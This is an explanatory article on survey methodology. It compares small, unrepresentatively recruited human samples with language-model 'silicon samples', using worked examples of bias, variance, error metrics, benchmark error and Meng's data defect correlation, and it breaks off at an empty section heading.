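# Selection bias and machine bias in survey estimates: comparing small unrepresentative samples with simulated respondents

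## Two imperfect ways to estimate what a population thinks

A survey estimates what a population thinks from the answers of some of its members. Good surveys are slow and expensive, largely because researchers must persuade a random selection of people to take part. Only roughly 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts, according to *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026). Researchers who cannot afford such a survey have long surveyed whoever is easy to reach instead, such as students, colleagues or volunteers from the internet. Large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, became another option in the 2020s. A model can answer questions in the role of a member of the population, or directly estimate how the population would answer.

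Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a country's adults would lower the voting age to 16. The true share, unknown to the researcher, is 40%. The researcher can afford to interview 50 people, found on a university campus, at work and among friends of friends, or could instead put the question to a language model. Morris and colleagues price 15,000 interviews on a commercial panel at $65,000 to $70,000. At that rate, 50 interviews would cost a little over $200. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) reports that a recent OpenAI model costs about one cent for each simulated person, who answers 27 questions, so the same money would buy more than 20,000 simulated people. Money therefore limits the number of real people far more than the number of simulated ones.

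### The errors in each estimate

The population here is every adult in the country. The estimand is the exact quantity the researcher wants to estimate, which here is the share of those adults who would say yes to this question, as worded, at this time. The difference in that share between younger and older adults would be a different estimand, and a source that estimates the overall share well may estimate this difference badly.

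We know the true figure is 40% only because the example is invented. In practice, anyone who tests a method needs a benchmark, which is a figure to treat as the truth, such as a census count, an election result or a large high-quality survey. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) notes that benchmarks have errors too, including gaps in coverage, refusals and faulty measurement. If a benchmark survey put support at 43% when the truth was 40%, an estimate of 43% would be scored as perfect despite being three points too high.

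Even a random draw of 50 adults will rarely contain exactly 20 supporters. Sampling error is this chance difference between a random sample and its population, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Selection bias arises because the people who end up in a sample differ from those who do not. A sample recruited on a campus has too many young adults, who may like the proposal more than older adults do, and a second day of recruiting there adds more of them. Recruitment matters for professional polls too. Pew Research Center picks home addresses at random and writes to them, and its *Q&A* on the state of polling contrasts this with "opt-in" surveys, which people sign up for themselves. Opt-in surveys can come close to random ones on the opinion of all adults, but they have produced false figures for young adults and for rare behaviours.

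A model's estimate also contains both chance error and systematic error. The same model with the same prompt gives somewhat different answers from run to run, and the resulting chance error, called Monte Carlo error, shrinks with more runs. Machine bias is the systematic error that remains regardless of the number of runs. Boelaert and colleagues coined the term in *Machine Bias* (2025) for a pattern in which the models' answers on each topic differ widely from human answers but vary little among themselves, and the direction of the error changes at random from topic to topic. Where that pattern holds, a researcher who learns that a model overstates support for one policy cannot correct its answer about another by subtracting the same amount.

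One quantity puts all these errors on a common scale. Let θ be the true share, t the estimate, and m the average of t over many repetitions of the same procedure. The error in any single estimate splits into two parts:

t − θ = (t − m) + (m − θ)

Squaring both sides gives

(t − θ)² = (t − m)² + 2(t − m)(m − θ) + (m − θ)²

Now average over the repetitions. The middle term vanishes, because t falls above and below m in equal measure while m − θ stays constant. The average of (t − m)² is the variance of the estimate, and m − θ is its bias. Hence

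mean squared error = variance + squared bias

For a yes/no question and n independent answers, the variance is m(1 − m)/n. The table applies this to the voting-age question, using two invented percentages. It assumes that 45% of the people within the researcher's reach would say yes, a selection bias of five points, and that the model answers yes 50% of the time, a machine bias of ten points. The middle columns are in squared percentage points, and the last column takes the square root to convert back to percentage points.

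| Source | Average estimate | Variance | Squared bias | Mean squared error | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people drawn at random | 40% | 48 | 0 | 48 | 6.9 |
| 50 people within easy reach | 45% | 49.5 | 25 | 74.5 | 8.6 |
| 50 simulated answers | 50% | 50 | 100 | 150 | 12.2 |
| 1,000 simulated answers | 50% | 2.5 | 100 | 102.5 | 10.1 |
| 10,000 simulated answers | 50% | 0.25 | 100 | 100.25 | 10.0 |

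Going from 50 simulated answers to 1,000 removes nearly all the variance and leaves an error of about ten points. Adding another 9,000 barely reduces it. Bias also limits what a larger sample of real people can achieve, though here the limit is lower. Surveying 500 people from the researcher's circle would bring the typical error to 5.5 points, and no number of them would bring it below five. Which method is more accurate depends on the two biases. If the researcher's circle had overstated support for the proposal by ten points, the sample of 50 people would have had a typical error of 12.2 points, larger than that of the 1,000 simulated answers.

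The usual margin of error reflects variance but not bias, so it can mislead badly. Suppose the true share is 45% but the model's is 50%. With 1,000 simulated answers averaging 50%, the standard 95% interval runs from about 47% to 53% and excludes the truth. With 50 real people averaging 45%, the interval runs from about 31% to 59%, which is wide but includes the truth. For these same shares, Hou and Wang calculated that 81.4% of nominal 95% intervals contain the truth with 100 simulated answers, but only 10.9% do with 1,000. Morris and colleagues, whose firm Verasight sells surveys of real people, saw the same limit in practice when they raised the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 and the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7.

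### How a silicon sample is made

A silicon sample is a set of survey answers that a language model generates in place of people. The idea and the name come from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), published in *Political Analysis* in 2023. The researchers gave OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 short first-person backstories built from the records of real participants in American surveys, and had it complete sentences, such as one stating how the person voted. For the 2016 presidential election, the simulated voters gave Donald Trump 43.2% of the two-party vote, compared with 47.7% among the real participants.

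The researcher first chooses personas, which are descriptions of the people the model will answer as. Argyle and colleagues took theirs from a nationally representative survey because the people who write on the internet, and so supply a model's training text, aren't representative of the electorate. For the voting-age question, a researcher might take 1,000 records from a census, each with an age, sex, education and region. Morris and colleagues took records from US census microdata, then used statistical models fitted to about 15,000 earlier interviews to guess each person's party, ideology and past vote. Their finished poll was off by 6.6 points on average, and they attributed about 3.6 of those points to errors in these guesses.

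Simulated answers can be wrong even when the mix of personas is correct. Hou and Wang give the example of a population with two equal groups, in which 30% of one and 70% of the other say yes, for an overall share of 50%. A model estimates 40% and 80% for the two groups, and the researcher mistakenly draws 70% of the personas from the first group. The resulting estimate is 52%, close to the true share. Correcting the mix raises the estimate to 60%, because oversampling the first group had offset most of the model's overestimate.

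Next, the researcher typically tells the model to assume it is a person of a given age, sex, country, education and social class, and asks how it would answer the question. *Synthetic social data* (Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo, 2025) used a prompt of this kind. Most researchers open a new session for each request so that one answer cannot influence another. Lam and colleagues compared this slow method with a faster one, in which a persona answers the whole questionnaire at once. The faster method cost half as much and matched the human data at least as well.

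Finally, the researcher collects the answers and averages them, often weighting them by counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known population totals. The estimate can depend on whether the researcher records each answer as a probability or as a single choice. If the model gives each of 1,000 personas a 40% chance of saying yes, averaging those chances produces an estimate of 40%, but recording each persona's most likely answer produces 1,000 noes and an estimate of zero.

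Many such choices affect the results even though they look harmless. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) revisits the part of Argyle and colleagues' work that compared how strongly pairs of survey answers are related in human and simulated data. The correlation between the human pattern and the simulated one ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, depending on the set-up. Two researchers with the same question and the same personas could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the method.

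Researchers can also skip the personas. They describe the population, give the model the question and its options, and ask what percentage of people chose each one. Hou and Wang call the result an aggregate prediction. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this method for most of the sixteen models they tested in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*. With three of the models, they also tried averaging the answers of sixteen personas and found no consistent gain. The personas did slightly better with a small open model, slightly worse with Claude Fable 5.2 and clearly worse with GPT-6.1 Sol. Sixteen personas is a small panel, so a larger one might still help.

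Asking a model directly does not remove machine bias. When Bang and colleagues sent the same requests to four models twice, the errors of the two runs correlated at 0.92 to 0.96, and averaging the runs improved accuracy by only 1% to 3%. Nearly all of the error was systematic, so repeating the requests could not remove it.

A direct estimate provides no individual records. With a silicon sample, the researcher can compare young and old, or see whether supporters of a lower voting age also support some other reform. But these comparisons may not be reliable. In their study of Singapore, Lam and colleagues found that the simulated people's average answers were moderately accurate, but that the answers varied too little and misrepresented which opinions people tend to hold together. Researchers can also combine the two methods. Morris and colleagues shifted their personas' answers halfway towards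 a direct estimate, which helped most on difficult questions about recent events.

### Three positions on the choice

Ivetta and colleagues argue that even a small, skewed sample of real people is a better guide than a model. They grant that such a sample is biased, but judge current models to be more biased, based on a comparison of six models with human answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs. Pew Research Center also insists on surveying real people, but would not accept just any small sample. One of its reasons is that polls give the public a voice, which would matter even if simulations were perfectly accurate. Pew's own tests, reported in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026), found that simulated surveys estimate public opinion poorly and are especially prone to error for Republicans and Black adults.

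Others think a model can stand in for a small poll. On 961 questions from older surveys, the best model Bang and colleagues tested was about as accurate, on average, as 23 people drawn at random. They caution that a model alone cannot safely replace interviews on a single high-stakes question. Morris and colleagues are sceptical of the approach, but their simulation came within 2.1 points of real polling on approval of President Trump. It missed by 12.8 points on whether people had heard of recent events in Venezuela. They regard simulated results as predictions of opinion, which are only as good as the model's knowledge of the subject.

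These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because 23 people drawn at random usually give a more accurate estimate than 23 people from the researcher's circle. In the voting-age example, the 50 people within easy reach give an estimate only as accurate as one from about 32 random people. If the circle were more lopsided, their estimate would be less accurate than one from 23 random people.

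The remaining position is that the researcher should use both sources. Bang and colleagues recommend averaging a model's estimate with real answers, weighting the estimate as if it came from as many respondents as the model's past accuracy justifies. Hou and Wang describe rectification, in which the researcher measures the model's errors on people whose real answers are known, then uses those errors to correct the estimate for everyone else. Both methods work most simply when the real people are a random sample. With 50 people from a campus and an office, the correction may carry their selection bias into the result unless the researcher can account for how they entered the sample.

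## Deciding what makes one estimate more faithful than another

A researcher has to choose an estimand, a measure of error and a benchmark to judge whether a model or a small sample is more faithful to a population. Changing any of these can change which one is judged more faithful, even if the answers from both stay the same.

### Errors in one figure and in a set of shares

Absolute error is the distance between an estimate and the truth, regardless of direction, so misses in opposite directions cannot cancel in an average. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, used it to rank American pollsters for *Newsweek* after the November 2026 elections. If a poll had the Democrat ahead by two points and the Democrat won by six, the poll's error was four points. In close Senate races, the pollsters' average errors in the lead ranged from 2.10 to 7.15 points. With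 two candidates, a four-point error in the lead is only a two-point error in each candidate's share, so a fair comparison of survey samples and simulated respondents uses the same quantity for both.

Squared error gives large misses more weight. Suppose one source misses two questions by five points each, while another gets the first exactly right and misses the second by nine. The second source has the lower average absolute error (4.5 points against 5) but the higher root mean squared error (6.4 against 5). Each source is closer on one question, so counting how often each comes closer produces a tie. A researcher who could tolerate many small errors but not one large one should prefer the first source.

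Many survey questions have more than two options, so the estimate is a share for each option. In the invented example below, people rate a proposal from 1 to 4. Public opinion is polarised, but the model's simulated answers cluster in the middle, and the sample contains too many opponents.

| | Truth | Model | Skewed sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of 1 | 40% | 0% | 50% |
| Rating of 2 | 10% | 50% | 10% |
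| Rating of 3 | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Rating of 4 | 40% | 0% | 30% |
| Mean rating | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Absolute error of the mean | | 0 | 0.3 |
| Squared error of the shares | | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Total variation distance | | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Earth mover's distance | | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The model wins on the mean and loses on everything else. If c is the estimated share for an option and θ the true share, the squared error of the shares is the sum of (c − θ)² over all options, which is the measure Bang and colleagues use. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

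total variation distance = ½ Σ |c − θ|

Total variation distance is the fraction of answers that must move to another option to make the two distributions match. Here 80% of the model's answers would have to move, but only 10% of the sample's. Earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance, also counts how far they move. The sample's misplaced answers must move three steps, from 1 to 4, so its distance is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

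Real models make this kind of error. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict how 340 participants in the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, had answered a five-point question on whether vaccines are safe. Gemini 3 Flash's average prediction was only 0.05 points from the human average. But it predicted the neutral answer for 1% of participants, when 26% had chosen it, and put 63% of its predictions in a single category.

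Even two measures of distance between distributions can rank the same models differently. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compares models with human security experts, and the models rank very differently on Jensen–Shannon divergence, which reflects overall similarity, than on a chi-square score, which heavily penalises relative errors in rare answers. If 4% of people choose an option and a model estimates 1%, the estimate is only three points off but too low by a factor of four. That error hardly matters for a question about the majority view, but it would badly distort an estimate of how many people support political violence.

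### Group differences and cancelling errors

An estimate can be right about a whole population and wrong about every group in it. Suppose a population has two equal groups, A and B, and 30% of A and 70% of B support a policy. A model estimates support at 10% in A and 90% in B. A researcher also interviews 40 people from A and 10 from B. The people interviewed are typical of their groups. The table shows the average estimate each source would give.

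| Source | Support in A | Support in B | Overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 30% | 70% | 50% | 40 points |
| Model | 10% | 90% | 50% | 80 points |
| 50 people, mostly from A | 30% | 70% | 38% | 40 points |

The model's overall share is exact, but its gap between the groups is 40 points too large, twice the true one. The lopsided sample of 50 interviews has a typical error, including sampling error, of about 14 points for the overall share and 16 for the gap. The model is therefore far better than the sample for predicting a referendum, but far worse for studying how divided the groups are.

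The error in an estimated gap between two groups is the error in one group's estimate minus the error in the other's. If both errors are the same, they cancel in the gap but still distort the estimate of overall support. For example, if true support is 30% in one group and 70% in the other, a model that estimates 40% and 80% gets the 40-point gap right but overstates overall support by ten points.

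Hou and Wang split the error in an overall share into a part due to who is simulated and a part due to how they answer. For each group, let p be its share of the population and q its share of the simulated people. Let μ be the proportion of real people in the group who say yes, and ν the proportion of simulated people who do. Then

total error = Σ (q − p)ν + Σ p(ν − μ)

The first sum is the error in composition, and the second is the error in the answers. In the example from the previous section, where the simulated share was 52% and the true share was 50%, composition contributed −8 points and the answers +10. Weighting can remove only the composition error, and sometimes not all of it, because a sample with the right numbers of women and young people may still contain too few young women.

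In the table above, the model's composition is correct, and the errors that cancel are all in the second sum. Its error of −20 points in A offsets its error of +20 in B because the groups are the same size. In a population with 60% in A and 40% in B, the same model would estimate support at 42% when the truth was 46%. Getting the overall share exactly right in one population is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well in another country, or in the same country after its population has changed.

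### Predicting individual answers

If the personas come from real survey participants, a researcher can check how often the model gives the same answer as the person. This individual accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of a population estimate. Suppose 60% of people support a policy, and nothing in their personas distinguishes supporters from opponents. A model that answers yes for everyone matches 60% of the individual answers, but its estimate of support is 100%. If it instead answers yes for a random 60% of them, its estimate is exactly right, but it matches only 52% of the individual answers (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

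*Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (2026) points out that accuracy takes only a model's most likely answer into account, so a model that gives yes a 60% chance scores the same as one that gives it a 100% chance. When a person gives a less common answer, a model that wrongly expected that answer scores higher than one with exactly the right probabilities. This second problem averages out over many similar people, but accuracy still doesn't distinguish the 60% model from the 100% one.

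Hou and Wang recommend scoring the probabilities themselves. The penalty is the sum, over all options, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the option the person chose and 0 for the others. On average, this penalty is lowest for a model that states the true probabilities. In the example, a model that states 60% has an average penalty of 0.48 and one that states 100% has an average penalty of 0.80, although both have an accuracy of 60%.

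*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; updated November 2026) tested how accurately a model could predict individual people's answers. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, and the participants also completed surveys and experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey. Given the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions, it was right 72.8% of the time. With only demographic details, it was right 60.4% of the time, barely better than the 59.3% achieved by giving everyone the sample's most common answer.

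When the participants answered the same questions two weeks later, they repeated their earlier answers 79.5% of the time. This is a useful comparison for the model's 72.8%, but a model could score higher than 79.5%. If each person has an 80% chance of saying yes on any given day, two answers from the same person will agree 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. So dividing 72.8% by 79.5% doesn't show that the model captured nine-tenths of what anyone could predict.

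Park and colleagues also looked for distortions across the whole sample. With interviews and surveys, the simulated answers had 87% of the human spread, up from 70% with demographics alone. The average correlation between pairs of answers was 0.12 among the participants, 0.36 in the demographic simulation and 0.21 in the simulation with interviews and surveys. The richer information removed about half of each distortion, but it didn't improve predictions of choices in economic games with real money. Researchers who can't afford a survey also can't afford to interview everyone for two hours, so the demographic results are the better guide to an ordinary silicon sample.

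Improving a model's agreement with individual respondents can make its overall distribution of answers less accurate. Huang and Lee rewrote a casual prompt as a formal survey record and asked about confidence in the government's oversight of vaccine safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers then agreed better with those of the individuals, on a measure that corrects for chance agreement and penalises distant misses more than near ones, but their distribution moved further from the human one. The effect was small, and the same change brought the other two models' distributions closer to the human one. Two questions and 340 people are enough to show that the two kinds of accuracy sometimes move in opposite directions, but not how often.

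### Six levels of evidence

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) gives separate scores for individuals, whole populations and subgroups, on the grounds that a single overall number hides important failures. Hou and Wang distinguish six levels. They found 27 reports that compared simulated with human data and counted how many had evidence at each level. Some reports count at more than one level.

| Level | What the simulation has to get right | Reports |
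|---|---|---|
| Individual responses | Each person's answer | 6 |
| Marginal distributions | The share choosing each option, one question at a time | 23 |
| Joint structure | How answers to different questions, or at different times, go together | 5 |
| Subgroup contrasts | Differences between groups | 19 |
| Parameter estimation | Population averages after correction with human answers, and the effects of experiments | 7 |
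| Inferential validity | Intervals that contain the truth as often as they claim | 2 |

Most of the evidence concerns single questions, so a researcher who wants to know how opinions go together has much less to rely on. Even among estimates of the same kind, the purpose matters. In one set of American survey experiments that Hou and Wang review, GPT-4's forecasts of the effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, but the real effects grew by only 0.56 points for each point the model predicted. Such forecasts could help someone choose which of ten messages to test, but they would mislead someone calculating how many participants the test needs, because exaggerated effects make the required sample look too small.

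Bisbee and colleagues showed in 2024 that simulated respondents can match average survey answers fairly well but still misrepresent how those answers vary with people's characteristics. They used early versions of ChatGPT to simulate participants in the American National Election Studies, a survey of voters, and had them rate their feelings towards social and political groups. The average ratings were fairly close to the human ones. But when the researchers estimated how the ratings varied with characteristics such as age or party, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the human data, as Hou and Wang report. Because the models were early ones, the 48% is weak evidence about current models.

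Simulated people can also reproduce the share of respondents giving each answer to every question without individually resembling real people. Suppose half a population answers yes to two questions and the other half answers no to both. If half the simulated people answer yes and then no, and the rest no and then yes, every share is a correct 50%, yet no simulated person matches a real one. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) devised a measure of this failure, the respondent coverage gap, in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*. They measured the distance between each real respondent and the simulated one with the most similar answers to 100 questions. They then divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the same figure for real respondents and their nearest real neighbours. A ratio of 1 means that the simulated people cover the population as well as another human sample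 would.

One test compared groups of 100 people simulated by six models with groups of 100 real people with the same characteristics, using two surveys of Americans. The ratios were 1.20 to 1.28 on the World Values Survey and 1.28 to 1.37 on the American National Election Studies. A simple program that drew each answer independently from the human shares for that question did better, at 1.16 and 1.25. A statistical model that also reproduced how pairs of answers go together reached 1.04 and 1.09. Both used the human answers, which the language models didn't have, so a researcher without a survey couldn't use them instead, but they show how much a simulation could achieve with the right shares and correlations.

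Kumagae and Kaneko then adjusted the models' answers so that the shares for every question matched the human ones. The ratios fell to between 1.13 and 1.23, so wrong shares explained only part of the gap. Generating more simulated people lowered the ratios slowly, and three models still had ratios of 1.09 to 1.13 with 10,000 people in each group. Some models produced people who were too typical, and others produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent. More capable models usually did better, though none matched the statistical model. These errors are a serious problem for a company that wants to divide its customers into types, but they don't affect someone who needs only one share.

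Simulations that are more accurate at one level can even be less accurate at another. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* used 252 set-ups to simulate 85 people's answers on two psychological scales. The set-ups that best ranked people by their belief in a just world tended to be slightly worse at estimating how that belief was related to racial preferences. A set-up's fit to the distribution of answers on one scale was not significantly related to its fit on the other.

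### Intervals that contain the truth

Bias makes a 95% interval contain the truth less than 95% of the time, and the shortfall is greater the larger the bias is relative to the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error. By a formula that Hou and Wang derive, the interval contains the truth 83% of the time when the bias equals the standard error, 48% when it is twice as large, and 15% when it is three times as large.

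A more accurate estimate can therefore have a less reliable interval. In the voting-age example, a sample of the 50 people within easy reach has a bias of five points and a standard error of seven, which gives a typical error of 8.6 points. Its intervals contain the truth about 89% of the time. Suppose a model has a bias of seven points and gives 1,000 answers. Its typical error is lower, at 7.2 points, but its intervals contain the truth less than 1% of the time. The model is the better choice for someone who needs a single best guess, provided they ignore its margin of error.

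Intervals can also be right on average but unreliable for particular questions. Hou and Wang give the example of a method whose intervals contain the truth 99% of the time on nine-tenths of questions and 59% of the time on the rest. The average is exactly 95%, so a researcher whose question belongs to the difficult tenth could not tell from it that the interval is unreliable.

### Errors in the benchmark

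If the benchmark is a random sample with no bias, its sampling error adds to the apparent error of whatever the researcher tests against it:

expected squared difference from the benchmark = mean squared error + variance of the benchmark

Sampling error in a benchmark survey adds to the expected squared error of any estimate compared with it, provided the estimate is unrelated to the benchmark's chance error. For a share near 50%, a benchmark of 1,000 people adds only 2.5 squared percentage points. A subgroup of 50 people adds 50, so even a perfect estimate would appear to miss by about seven points. Adding the same amount to every source's error makes the sources look more alike. With a subgroup of 50, two sources with true squared errors of 25 and 100 would appear to have errors of 75 and 150, so a fourfold difference would look twofold. Bang and colleagues subtract the expected sampling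 variance when they test models on subgroups of weekly polls.

Small benchmarks can make a comparison almost uninformative. The 85 people in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* showed a correlation of 0.26 between the two scales. When the researcher repeatedly split them into random halves, the two halves' correlations typically differed by 0.24. The simulated correlations typically differed from the human ones by 0.26, only slightly more than the halves differed from each other.

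Bias in the benchmark is harder to deal with, because it can change which source appears better. When the truth is 40% and the benchmark is 43%, an estimate of 44% looks more accurate than one of 38%, although it is twice as far from the truth. A source that shares the benchmark's bias, such as a small sample recruited from the same volunteer panel, has an advantage. The benchmark may also describe a different population from the one of interest. Huang and Lee compared their models with an unweighted sample of 340 people who had complete data, so their results concern those 340 people and not all Americans.

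The 2026 US House elections show how much the choice of benchmark can matter. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) simulated voters and estimated a Democratic lead of 18.7 points. The polling average was 8.7 points, and the researchers concluded that their method leaned left. According to the pollster G. Elliott Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, the Democrats were on course to win by about 14 points. The simulation was ten points from the polling average but only about five from the result, and the polls missed by a similar amount in the opposite direction. One national result can't establish which method is better, but it does show that a simulation's distance from the polls can be a poor measure of its distance from the vote.

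### Whether a model can measure opinion

Some critics object that polls and models do different things, so comparing their accuracy misses the point. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) distinguishes measurements, which concern something that already exists, from forecasts, which predict a quantity that has yet to occur, such as a count of ballots. Nobody needs to talk to voters to forecast an election, and Recht considers language models excellent at prediction. He doubts that their answers measure public opinion, partly because it is unclear what even a real poll measures. Pew Research Center's vice president Courtney Kennedy raises a related objection, that polls give the public a voice.

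An estimate's error doesn't depend on how the researcher arrived at it, so two methods can be compared even if they work differently. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris and colleagues scored simulated voters and polling averages against the results of the same 14 races. They fixed both sets of estimates five weeks before election day. The simulation's root mean squared error was 8.3 points and the polls' was 6.4. The simulation had the correct winner in nine races and the polls in ten. A single national swing affected all 14 races, so this is weaker evidence than 14 independent tests would be.

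Polls also contain forecasts. Recht points out that pollsters adjust their results with predictive models because they can't obtain truly random samples. Kennedy acknowledges that some recent election polls with random samples were far off because of bad weighting. Morris argues that in 2026 people's answers were largely sound, but pollsters wrongly predicted who would vote. In his September and October polls, respondents who said they would definitely vote favoured the Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the result of about 14. His final published poll had the Democrats ahead by 12. He notes that this comparison can't rule out every kind of bias in who responded.

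The distinction still matters in some situations. Most opinions are never put to a vote, so a model's estimates of them can only be checked against a survey of real people. Real answers can also reflect events that the model has no information about. If a scandal cut support for a lower voting age from 40% to 30% this week, even a skewed sample would probably show a fall, while a model without access to the news would give the same estimate as before. If a government consults the public because citizens have a right to be heard, accurately predicting their answers doesn't fulfil its duty to listen to them. A company choosing between two package designs has no such duty, and can reasonably use whichever source has the smaller expected error.

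The objection also supports a convenience sample less than it may seem to, because such a sample measures only the opinions of the people in it. Extending their answers to the whole country requires an assumption about everyone else, and that assumption can be as wrong as a model's prediction.

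## Separating chance from recruitment in a human sample

Anyone who compares a small human sample with a model needs to know how much of the sample's error comes from chance and how much from recruitment, and how these proportions change with sample size.

### Chance error and selection bias

For a population share p and a random sample of n people, the typical size of the chance error is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

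When opinion is evenly split, the standard error is 11.2 percentage points with 20 people, 5 with 100 and 1.1 with 2,000. The size of the population hardly matters. A random sample of 1,000 people gives almost as precise an estimate for a country of 200 million as for a town of 100,000.

The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to end up in the sample. Suppose instead that each person has their own chance of responding, π, and let Y be 1 for people who hold the view in question and 0 for everyone else. Write E for an average over the whole population. The expected share among respondents is then E(πY)/E(π), and the true share is E(Y). Subtracting one from the other gives

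selection bias = E(πY)/E(π) − E(Y) = [E(πY) − E(π)E(Y)] / E(π) = Cov(π, Y) / E(π)

Selection bias is the covariance between the chance of responding and the answer, divided by the average chance of responding. It is positive if people who hold the view being measured are more likely to respond, and zero if responding is uncorrelated with the answer. The formula doesn't include the sample size.

In the voting-age example, 40% of adults are in favour. If 3% of supporters and 2% of everyone else respond, supporters respond 1.5 times as often. Among 1,000 adults, the 400 supporters supply 12 respondents and the other 600 also supply 12, so the expected result is 50%, which is ten points too high. The formula gives the same error. The average chance of responding is 0.024, the covariance is 0.012 − 0.024 × 0.4 = 0.0024, and 0.0024/0.024 is 0.10.

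If 30% of supporters and 20% of the others had responded, the bias would still be ten points, because only the ratio of the two rates matters. A low response rate is therefore not evidence of bias in itself, and a higher one reduces the bias only if it brings that ratio closer to one.

| People interviewed | Chance error (points) | Selection bias (points) | Typical error (points) | Part of the mean squared error due to selection |
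|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 | 10 | 15.0 | 44% |
| 25 | 10.0 | 10 | 14.1 | 50% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 10 | 11.2 | 80% |
| 500 | 2.2 | 10 | 10.2 | 95% |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 10 | 10.1 | 99% |

Near an even split, chance and a ten-point recruitment bias contribute equally to the error in a sample of 25 people. In general, their contributions are equal when n = m(1 − m)/b², where n is the sample size, m is the share the sample gives on average and b is the bias. Near an even split, that is 100 people for a bias of five points and 625 for a bias of two. Recruitment is therefore the larger source of error only once the sample is no longer small. With a ten-point bias, going from 20 people to 40 would reduce the typical error from 15.0 points to 12.7, while going from 2,000 to 4,000 would reduce it by about 0.03 points.

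Small samples also mislead less, because their margins of error are wide. In this example, the usual 95% interval contains the truth about 85% of the time with 20 people, about half the time with 100 and almost never with 2,000. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Xiao-Li Meng (2018) uses the term "big data paradox" for the general pattern in which more data makes us more confident in a wrong answer.

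Whether an error counts as chance or bias depends on what the researcher imagines repeating. If one person surveys their own circle repeatedly, the circle's political lean shifts every result in the same direction, so it is a bias. But if a thousand people each survey their own circle, the circles lean in different directions, and much of the error looks like chance. A person with only one circle still cannot remove its lean by interviewing more friends. A standard error formula that treats 50 friends as 50 independent draws leaves out this lean.

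### Meng's identity

The covariance formula gives the average error over many samples. Meng derived a version that gives the exact error of a single sample. Let R be 1 for each person whose answer the researcher has and 0 for everyone else, and let f be the fraction of the population in the sample. Putting R in place of π gives an error of Cov(R, Y)/f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so

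error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers, which is 0.5 for an even split, and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and holding the view. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. The identity is a rearrangement of the definition of an average, so it holds for any sample, random or not, as long as the recorded answers are accurate.

Suppose 100,000 people out of 200 million answer an online poll on an evenly split question, and ρ is 0.005. Then f is 0.0005, √((1 − f)/f) is 44.7, and the error is 0.005 × 44.7 × 0.5 = 0.112, or about 11 points. Setting this equal to the standard error of a random sample gives the number of random people who would do as well:

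effective sample size ≈ f / ((1 − f)ρ²)

The answer is 20. All but 20 of the 100,000 interviews add nothing to the accuracy of the estimate.

A correlation as small as 0.005 can reflect a large difference in participation when nearly everyone, whatever their opinion, is missing from the sample. In this example, it means that 0.061% of supporters answered the poll and 0.039% of opponents did, so supporters were almost 1.6 times as likely to take part.

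Meng estimated the correlation ρ from the 2016 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey of Americans, using 35,829 respondents whom public records confirmed as voters. For supporters of Hillary Clinton, the estimates for the 50 states and Washington, DC centred on zero. For supporters of Donald Trump, they centred on about −0.005, and nearly all were negative. The usual 95% intervals contained Clinton's actual share in 26 of the 51 places but Trump's in only three, all small. Meng left the answers unweighted to measure the defect in the raw sample. By his calculation, a survey of 2.3 million people with the same defect would estimate Trump's share no better than a random sample of 400.

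A value of ρ from a large survey can't be used to predict the error of a small one. With 20 people out of 200 million and a ρ of 0.005, the identity gives an error of 790 percentage points, which is impossible. On an evenly split question, ρ cannot exceed √(f/(1 − f)), the value it takes when every respondent holds the view. For 20 people that limit is 0.0003.

The correlation must shrink because a sample of 20 leaves out almost everyone on both sides. If supporters remain 1.6 times as likely to take part, ρ falls in proportion to the square root of f. This cancels the growth in √((1 − f)/f), so the bias stays at 11 points. The correlation due to selection is then about 0.00007, roughly what a random sample from this population would show by chance. A researcher can therefore apply the ratio of response rates from a large sample to a small one, rather than the correlation, but only if recruitment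 works the same way in both. Supporters' eagerness to click on an online poll is a poor guide to how many of a researcher's friends are supporters.

### Very large surveys of vaccine uptake

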